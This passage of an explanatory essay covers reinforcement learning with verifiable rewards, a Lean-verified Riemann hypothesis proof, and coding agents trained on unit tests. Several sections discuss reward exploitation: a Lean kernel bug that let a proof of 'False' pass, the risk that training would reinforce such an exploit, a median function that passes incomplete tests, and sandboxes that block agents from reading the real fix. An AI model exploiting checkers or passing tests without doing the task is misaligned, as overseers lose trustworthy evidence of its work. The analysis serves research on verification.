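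*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) questions whether a fall in pass@256 shows that a model has learned nothing new. Training may teach the model to solve some problems while making it lose others, so the total can fall despite the gains. After training, the model in the study solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Chance could explain part of this, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and may then succeed in a fresh set without having learned anything. In a second, more convincing experiment, training only on questions that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts raised pass@256 on the whole benchmark, while training on easier ones could lower it. The narrowing may therefore come from training models on problems they can already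 solve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem more than a third of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of samples from it would have contained the full solution.

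In a controlled setting, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that such improvement was limited to strategies the models had already seen. The study used two types of arithmetic problem, one suited to reasoning forwards and the other to reasoning backwards. Models that had seen only one strategy learned to apply it to longer problems, but made essentially no progress on the type that needed the other. A model that had seen both initially chose between them at random, and reinforcement learning taught it which to use.

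Two studies from November 2026 still disagree on whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers a model's success rate over many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.1 points on single attempts while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also count this as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly every problem and the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer. But a benchmark easy enough for the base model to reach 94.5% leaves little room to detect a new ability.

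*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a partial consensus that training mostly improves the model's choice among solutions on problems the base model can already solve, and may bring out new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although most of that evidence comes from small models. The largest base model in the comparison by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero.

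### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out ability a model already has, it might work even when the checker is wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model for such research, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
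|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the true one. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even Qwen gained less from these rewards on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than its training data. The true reward was clearly ahead on those problems, while the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

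Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes out a calculation as a Python program without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers using code reasoning to around 90% or more. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added about eight points, and an increase to 100% fewer than 12, so much of the 21.4-point gain must have another source.

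The clip term in GRPO may explain why random rewards change a model in a consistent direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can rise to at most 1, which is 1.11 times its old value, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2 times. It can, however, fall below the lower limit of 0.8 times. Random rewards push the word up as often as down, but only the downward pushes get cut off, so on balance its probability rises. Training therefore strengthens habits that were already strong, which improves the score if those habits happen to go with right answers, as they do in Qwen.

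Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence that memorization explained part of the apparent gain. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, which strongly suggests that it had memorized many of the older problems. Much of the apparent gain also came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since the untrained model did far better without the official chat template.

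The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on these problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance past the base model's measured ceiling, which is also evidence against the strictest form of the sharpening view.

The explanation is still disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports memorization and identifies network layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether contamination is the cause, because its training questions do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen's data. It attributes the changes mainly to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. But Wu and colleagues found memorization of the test, which clean training questions do not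 rule out.

By the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, *Spurious Rewards* warned in its summary that large gains on Qwen may not reflect any real improvement in capability, and recommended random rewards as a routine control. The same caution applies to the finding that a model learned well despite having 40% of its rewards reversed, because that was also a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed. RLVR does need a checker that is mostly right, but a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned from the checker's feedback.

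### Longer reasoning and the cost of more training

Some of the improvement comes from using more computing power when the model answers. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used developers' published charts to separate two effects of RLVR. It improves answers at a given length of reasoning, and it lets models make good use of much longer reasoning. In the first reasoning models, training noticeably improved results at a fixed length, but reasoning about 30 times as long contributed much more.

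Ord then compared how much each kind of computing power raises scores. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much computation per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, and the training line is about half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much training. The chart for OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this estimate: the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

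Increasing reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first because it used so little computing power, perhaps 1% as much as the original training on text. But a chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about the same amount for each. From that point, ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that further progress would depend more on long answers, which cost money every time somebody uses the model.

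R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 fits Ord's emphasis on the length of reasoning. But the checker also contributed to the longer reasoning. V3-Base did not reason at such length before training, and R1-Zero learned to do so only because longer attempts more often ended in right answers. Ord's analysis explains where developers bear the cost of the gains more than it explains what caused them.

The forecast is also less certain than the arithmetic, because OpenAI's charts for o1 had no numbers on the computing axis, most of the estimates rest on a single competition, and a line fitted to computing power leaves out the quality of the training tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that better tasks and checkers drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. It predicts that further improvements to them will keep progress on its existing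 trend, without a sudden jump, and calculates that $1 billion would buy a million training tasks at $1,000 each. Leading models have continued to improve quickly in 2026, but companies publish too little about their training to show how much of this came from more computation and how much from better tasks.

### What sharpening would mean for supervision

RLVR can still be a form of supervision even if it only makes better use of ability the model already has. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly once in 200 attempts. The correct answer is of little use to people who cannot judge the answers themselves, because they don't know which one it is. RLVR training uses an answer key to select the correct answers, and teaches the model to give its better answers first. The model may then give a good answer on its first attempt at a new question that has no key. This is close to what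 Carlsmith's hypothesis about checkable tasks requires, which is that training can get a capable model to do its best.

On that reading, though, the checker accounts for less of what models can do, and it could not take them far beyond what they had learned from human text. Further progress would depend on stronger base models. If RLVR also builds new abilities, the strong claim has more support, because a language model trained with a checker could then find methods that nobody had shown it, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go. People would also have less experience to help them judge those methods, and would rely more on the checker.

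R1's 26,000 mathematics questions all had reference answers, and Guo and colleagues left proofs out of the training data because it was too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. R1 therefore doesn't show whether people can accept work that is beyond them. Its rewards depended on the final answer and the format, so they didn't make the reasoning trustworthy. The reasoning reads like a person thinking aloud, but Guo and colleagues say they designed this first-person style for users' benefit, and they warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much.

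## The Riemann hypothesis proof and checking by Lean

A proof assistant can check whether an argument is valid, which an answer key like R1's cannot do, but someone must first write the argument in a formal language. In November 2026, mathematicians used the proof assistant Lean to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, about a day after the proof was released. Nobody had read the proof, which was 17 million lines long.

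### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof leaves no step for the reader to fill in. A computer checks it down to the rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

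In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Programming languages use types to distinguish kinds of data, such as numbers and text. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function, Lean only has to check that the input has type A, much as a compiler rejects a program that divides a number by a word.

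Users usually write short commands called tactics, such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction", rather than the proof object itself. Lean's front end expands the tactics into a complete proof object, and the kernel, Lean's core program, checks every logical step in it. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person, a language model or a faulty tactic produced the object, so nobody has to trust the part of Lean that searches for proofs.

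Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, and the Riemann hypothesis proof has roughly seven times as many.

### What the kernel cannot check

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean must give a natural number, so any result that would be negative becomes 0. "n − (n + 1) = 0" is therefore a provable theorem about natural numbers, even though the answer for integers is −1.

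Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a function E correctly counts the primes up to n, and states the theorem as E(n) − π(n) = 0, where π(n) is the true count. For integers, this means the two counts are equal. For natural numbers, it means only that E(n) is not larger than π(n), so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not show that E counts primes correctly.

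Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a similar example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

In a post on November 12, 2026, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI: whether the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians intend, whether the file compiles, whether that theorem is what the file actually proves, and whether the proof relies on a kernel bug. Eight days later, mathematicians had to answer all four about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

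### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It existed only as Lean code, with no paper to explain it.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. This function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers s. The values of s where the function is zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2.

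Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The usual zeta function has no value at 1 but, as with subtraction, a Lean function must return a value for every input, so the statement excludes that point.

The prover did not help write this line. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, and experts in Lean and number theory had since examined it carefully. Such a statement is easier to obtain for the Riemann hypothesis than for some other famous open problems. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, for example, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib.

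The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, relying on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions. He writes that Axiom's proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and block the proof, but it cannot rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

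### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Compiling a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also recommends using a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and could in theory delete a user's files.

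*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same exported file. This file contains only the proof objects, not the code that generated them, so checkers could work on it without being exposed to anything malicious in the original files.

But code that compiles may prove the wrong thing. The 17 million lines could redefine a symbol so that a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" becomes trivial, or add an axiom that assumes what they are supposed to prove. A program named comparator checks for both. Someone other than the prover writes a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The user also lists the permitted axioms, normally three standard ones, according to Lean's documentation for comparator. The program then checks that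 the prover's theorem, including every definition it relies on, is identical to the challenge.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed results on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code contains five main theorems. One is the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

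| Check | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Run every file through Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| Check the full export with nanoda, a separate kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| Check the full export with con-leche, another kernel | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
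| Check the compiled files with lean4lean, another kernel | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Compare the five theorems with the challenge file | All five match |

The challenge file and everything it depends on contain 51,692 declarations, about 3.5% of the number in the full proof. To trust the result, people need to worry about the meaning of only these declarations, most of which are long-established library code.

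The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on November 21, answering yes to each of Buzzard's questions and expressing "full confidence" in it. The same day, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished a separate round of checks, which produced no errors and is described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their tests. They published the logs and the files or scripts needed to repeat the work, so nobody has to rely on the agent's report.

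### OpenAI's October release

The Riemann hypothesis received this attention because it was famous. On October 6, OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, slightly fewer than that percentage implies. For about 38 of these (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

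OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It released the code as a supplement to the papers, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. A reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could still easily assume that the code verified more than it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that a formal proof of the same result would have exposed.

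When an AI writes both a paper and a Lean file, the two can also reach the same theorem by different arguments, and the one in the paper may be wrong even though the theorem is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a survey of the debate, cites research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Alpöge avoided this problem by not publishing a written proof.

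By mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on many of the papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but the delay shows that even automatic checking needs people willing to set it up and compare each statement with its paper.

### The soundness bug

The kernel is also a program, and in July 2026 it contained a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

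Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the mistake in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When a user defines a new type that contains itself inside another type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped any parameter that the definition mentioned but never used, so the kernel did not check it. A user could put an invalid expression there and prove "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from "False", including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Developers submitted a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

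More worryingly, the disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the neglected parameter, but the version Kumar used, about a week old, had an unrelated bug that made it accept the invalid expression. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Lean's release notes (2026) confirm that comparator did not protect against the exploit.

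Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson compared them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that won't start when the first one breaks down. Paulson knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Paulson blamed the amount of machinery Lean puts in its kernel.

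Soon afterward, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search for other mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every one the AI found. Independent checkers are useful because a false proof has to exploit a different fault in each one to pass them all. They offer less protection if an AI can search all of them for faults at the same time.

Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the kernel con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent too. A second kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. The two kernels rely on different compilers, so a bug in one compiler is probably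 absent from the other.

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, under heavy human supervision. Anthropic's models produced both the Riemann hypothesis proof and one of the programs that checked it, and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. Neither fact gives much reason for doubt, because nanoda and lean4lean come from other developers and also accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof. Sutherland also compiled that proof with a newer version of Lean than the one that fixed the Collatz bug. The Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved only if several separately written programs shared a fault, or had different faults that all let the same proof pass.

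### Lean as a training reward

So far, Lean has checked finished work. It can also supply a reward during training, as it did for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025.

AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero. The list of goals that remain to be proved replaces the board position, and a tactic replaces a move. Lean applies the tactic and returns the new list. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search. It proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. Each step subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, and the search scores the position by the hardest part.

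A theorem prover needs a supply of theorems to practice on, whereas a chess program can generate new practice by playing another game. DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. If Lean accepts a proof or disproof, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that led to it, and the improved network goes on to harder statements.

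Many of these translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the AI can practise proving or disproving. It therefore hardly matters during training whether a formal statement matches the informal one, although checking this takes more human judgement than any other part of accepting a theorem.

A bug in the kernel might do more damage in training than in a final check. A network that found something like the Collatz exploit could use it to prove any statement, and training would reinforce its use. Training also needs millions of checks, while the final check has to run only a few times and can take hours.

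In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For each hard problem, the system generated many variations and trained on them before solving the original. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

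AlphaProof is good evidence that a model trained with a proof checker can learn to prove theorems that most experts would find hard. People can follow the solutions to competition problems, so AlphaProof did not test whether people could accept a proof they could not understand. The Riemann hypothesis proof did test that, but it is much weaker evidence about training.

### Claude's training and Alpöge's guidance

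In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao describes the model behind the proof only as "an internal AI model". Public accounts of the proof do not explain which rewards Anthropic used to train it, or whether Lean supplied any of them. The model's ability might come from Lean rewards, other kinds of training, or extensive computation while it worked on the problem.

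Lean can also help without changing a model's weights. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) imagine AI systems that write formal proofs as they work and drop any line of reasoning that Lean rejects. Lean used this way resembles the scoring program in AlphaEvolve.

*Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement in which Alpöge recalls planning since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and learning every tool that might be relevant. The approach began with two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge steered the project towards a similar situation for the real problem, after which, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

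The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a simpler way to prove an already proven version of the hypothesis, for functions over finite number systems. Stepanov's argument uses zeros that count several times, which are hard to imitate with whole numbers. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the surprising suggestion of replacing them with a chain of operations called theta lifts, whose length grows as the square root of the range of numbers under study. The announcement dates the main steps from October 6 to November 16, though Alpöge and Claude had been working together for months.

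Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the view that expert guidance mattered, but nobody has reported a comparable attempt without it, so Marcus's conclusion is a guess. The account also comes from a participant who works for the company that built the model. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasted this long collaboration with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

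Alpöge first said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus and others repeated the figure. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. Mathematicians who were misled about the proof's length could still be right to accept the theorem, because Lean's check did not depend on anything the proof's author or the model said about it.

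### A certified proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians had relied on computers to verify proofs before, but usually somebody understood the proofs. Peter Scholze, one of the leading number theorists, had "some small lingering doubts" about a theorem of his own and asked for a formal check. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, the team that checked it did not fully understand the proof and used Lean as a guide. Scholze did understand it and could explain what its parts were for. But it is unclear whether even Alpöge follows the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

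On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. One expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft was written for people to read, but even after those months nobody knew whether it was right. Lean's users could determine in a day whether a proof more than 60 times as long was correct, though without learning why it worked.

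Mathematicians usually want the explanation as well. Buzzard's *FLT* (2026) noted that they learned essentially nothing new about the mathematics from Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, since it followed a proof they already trusted. It was valuable for showing what AI could formalize. Avigad and colleagues go further and argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, because mathematicians want to adapt ideas, find connections and improve definitions. Their argument undervalues a proof of an open problem, where the answer matters even without the explanation. But mathematicians get no method to use elsewhere from a theorem they can only cite.

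The explanation may come fairly quickly. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. They also released a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter edition and confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. Most of the original's length was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected.

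Rubinstein has also started a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second draft, dated November 22, has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on Lean for those hypotheses.

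## Coding agents trained on unit tests

Lean can confirm that a theorem holds for every whole number, but programmers usually check their code with unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it gives no direct evidence about any other input. Tests are much easier to write than proofs, though, and open-source projects have accumulated huge numbers of them. Developers now use these tests to train coding agents, language models that run commands and read the output before deciding what to do next.

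### From a bug report to a reward

Many training tasks come from problems that people have already solved. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a user opens an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer then submits a pull request containing a patch (a set of changes to the code) and often new tests to show that the patch works. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the pull request into the official version.

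SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turned such records from 12 Python projects into tasks for AI. Each task restores a project's files to how they were just before the fix and gives the agent the text of the issue. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with the necessary software installed, where it can search and edit files, run code and write its own tests. After it submits a patch, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The second set passes before and after a good fix, and catches patches that break something else.

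In training, the test results determine the reward. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a patch a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same reward as one that changes nothing.

The container also has to stop the agent from looking up the answer. A project's version history may include the real fix, so Song and colleagues disabled two commands for reading that history. The containers in *What Broke & Why* had no internet access.

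### Gains on short and long tasks

Song and colleagues published their whole training process. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for fairness. Two stronger models attempted thousands of other tasks, three to 12 times each. The team kept only attempts that passed the tests, and dropped tasks that the stronger models always or never solved. Training Qwen to imitate the roughly 12,600 remaining attempts raised its score to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning on test results then raised it to 61.4%.

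Reinforcement learning therefore contributed less than four points of a gain of more than 50. The tests contributed more than this, because they also selected the attempts for the model to imitate, but the stronger models had to produce those successful attempts first. *What Broke & Why* reports a failed attempt at reinforcement learning on a much smaller scale, using about 280 SWE-bench tasks and the same all-or-nothing reward.

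Leading models can now do much longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures this with a "time horizon", based on how long the tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had reached about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

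METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, based on a wider range of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

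We would expect this pattern if training on automatic checks had driven much of the progress, but it is not proof, partly because steady progress is easier to detect on tasks that a program can score.

### Why coding improved faster than computer use

Models have been slower to learn to operate websites and desktop programs than to write code, even though checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop is easy. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. For a coding task, they can start a thousand identical containers and put an agent in each, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

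Andrej Karpathy had listed similar conditions in November 2025, in a passage that Willison quoted. The environment must allow a fresh start, many attempts and an automatic reward for each one.

Identical starting points matter partly because GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If a shop runs out of stock between two attempts, the second may fail even though the agent acted just as well, and training will discourage good actions. Containers avoid this problem but take some engineering. Song and colleagues needed about 13,000 container images, spread over several machines.

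Patel mentions other possible causes, including that there is less high-quality training data combining text with images and that video quickly fills a model's context window. Patel's explanation is plausible but does not separate the effect of repetition from the effects of these other causes. The obstacle may also be temporary for computer use, since developers can build copies of popular websites. This currently takes a lot of labour, but AI agents may soon be able to do it. Patel sees no such shortcut for winning court cases or building a company, where the outcome may take years and nobody can replay the same events a thousand times.

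If Patel is right, progress in coding has come partly from automatic checking and partly from how easily attempts can be repeated. Many tasks with clear results can't be repeated as easily.

### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and it writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
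```

The function sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. Three hidden tests check that it returns 5 for [5], 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 7 for [9, 7, 8, 1, 2]. It passes all of them, but every list in the tests has an odd number of items. The median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5, halfway between the two middle numbers, but the function returns 3.

In training, this function would get a reward of 1, the same as a version that handled lists with both odd and even numbers of items. If a fourth test used a list with an even number of items, only the complete version would get that reward.

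### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Maintainers expect more of a patch than passing tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Its patches passed the tests from the original human pull requests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

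Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four ready, while the original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. The passing patches were therefore useful but unfinished. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the two projects.

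A larger comparison addressed both weaknesses. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary.

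METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even on this scale, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. By a rougher calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests, but only about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

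These figures don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. Improved code quality also accounted for most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models released since then may do considerably better.

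The maintainers could judge this work by reading it because the fixes were small. The human versions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average. A task that takes an expert 12 hours may produce far more code, and reviewers will find it harder to notice what the tests missed.

### Tests that reject good code

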